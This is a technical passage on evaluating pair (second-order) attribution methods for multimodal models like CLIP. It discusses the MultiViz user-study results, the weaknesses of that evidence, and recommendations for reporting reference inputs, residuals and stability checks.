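The best-known user studies of interactions between images and text come from Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*. MultiViz is a set of visualisation tools for models with several kinds of input. In one study, participants saw explanations of a model's behaviour and had to predict its output. Some saw only the importance of features within each input. Others also saw cross-modal interactions, and one group saw everything MultiViz offers, including similar examples and the internal features behind the prediction. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

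| Task and model | Importance only | With interactions | All of MultiViz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (LXMERT) | 55.0 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| Film genres (LRTF) | 50.0 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Emotion in video (MulT) | 71.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 |

When participants also saw interactions, their accuracy rose in all three tasks and they agreed with each other more. But each condition had only three participants, and their results varied widely. For film genres, accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but the standard deviations were 13.2 points without interactions and 7.6 with them. The other parts of MultiViz together added more than the interactions did.

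Baniecki and colleagues cite this work as showing that understanding complex multimodal models requires second-order attributions. The prediction study supports the weaker claim that they may help. It also doesn't cover CLIP, although CLIP is among the eight models Liang and colleagues analysed with MultiViz.

The explanations also differed from others in this field. MultiViz takes the second derivative of the output with respect to a word and each image region at the actual input, without using a reference input. It highlights the regions where this derivative is largest in magnitude, so it doesn't distinguish regions that raise the score from those that lower it.

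Zhao and colleagues' prediction study used CLIP, but with first-order maps. Baniecki and colleagues leave the usability of FIxLIP to future research. No published study appears to have tested whether pair attributions help people predict CLIP's scores better than saliency maps do. A good test would use captions that differ only in which object is red.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions along with the heatmaps. For pair attributions, these include the exact reference image and text, their scores, and the layer. "Black image, second-last layer, 50 steps" is enough to repeat the calculation on the same model if the text reference is also clear. For FIxLIP, they would include how patches and words were hidden, the value of p, the number of masks, and any filter that removed features before the fit.

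A report should also include the residual, the part of the score that the displayed values don't account for. Here is a made-up example for Integrated Jacobians:

| Quantity | Points |
|---|---|
| Score for the photograph and caption | 28.0 |
| Mixed difference | 6.0 |
| Sum of attributions over all positions | 5.9 |
| Sum over the displayed patches and words | 4.7 |

The 22-point gap between the first two rows comes from the reference scores. The next gap, 0.1, is the error from using a limited number of steps. The last 1.2 points belong to the class token and the caption's markers. Reporting only the total residual of 23.3 would hide these separate sources. For FIxLIP, the corresponding figure is the surrogate's error on masks it wasn't fitted to.

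Each source of variation needs its own stability check. For FIxLIP, a user can repeat the fit with new random masks and report the spread of the results. For Integrated Jacobians, the user can check whether the main pairs stay the same with a grey reference or at an earlier layer. For claims about CLIP in general, the user should also compare separately trained models.

Finally, the user should compare at least two methods on the same inputs, for example by calculating the rank correlation of their word-patch values. The methods define a pair's contribution differently, so they can disagree without either being faulty. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods rely on different assumptions, but both of these methods still reduce interactions among larger groups of words and patches to pairs.

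A method's errors are easier to find when the right answer is known. Baniecki and colleagues compared methods on a small transformer that adds integers, where a minus sign should have no effect without the number that follows it, but Integrated Hessians gave the minus sign an effect of its own. CLIP captions have no known right answer, so when two methods disagree about an important pair, the user should measure that pair's mixed difference directly.
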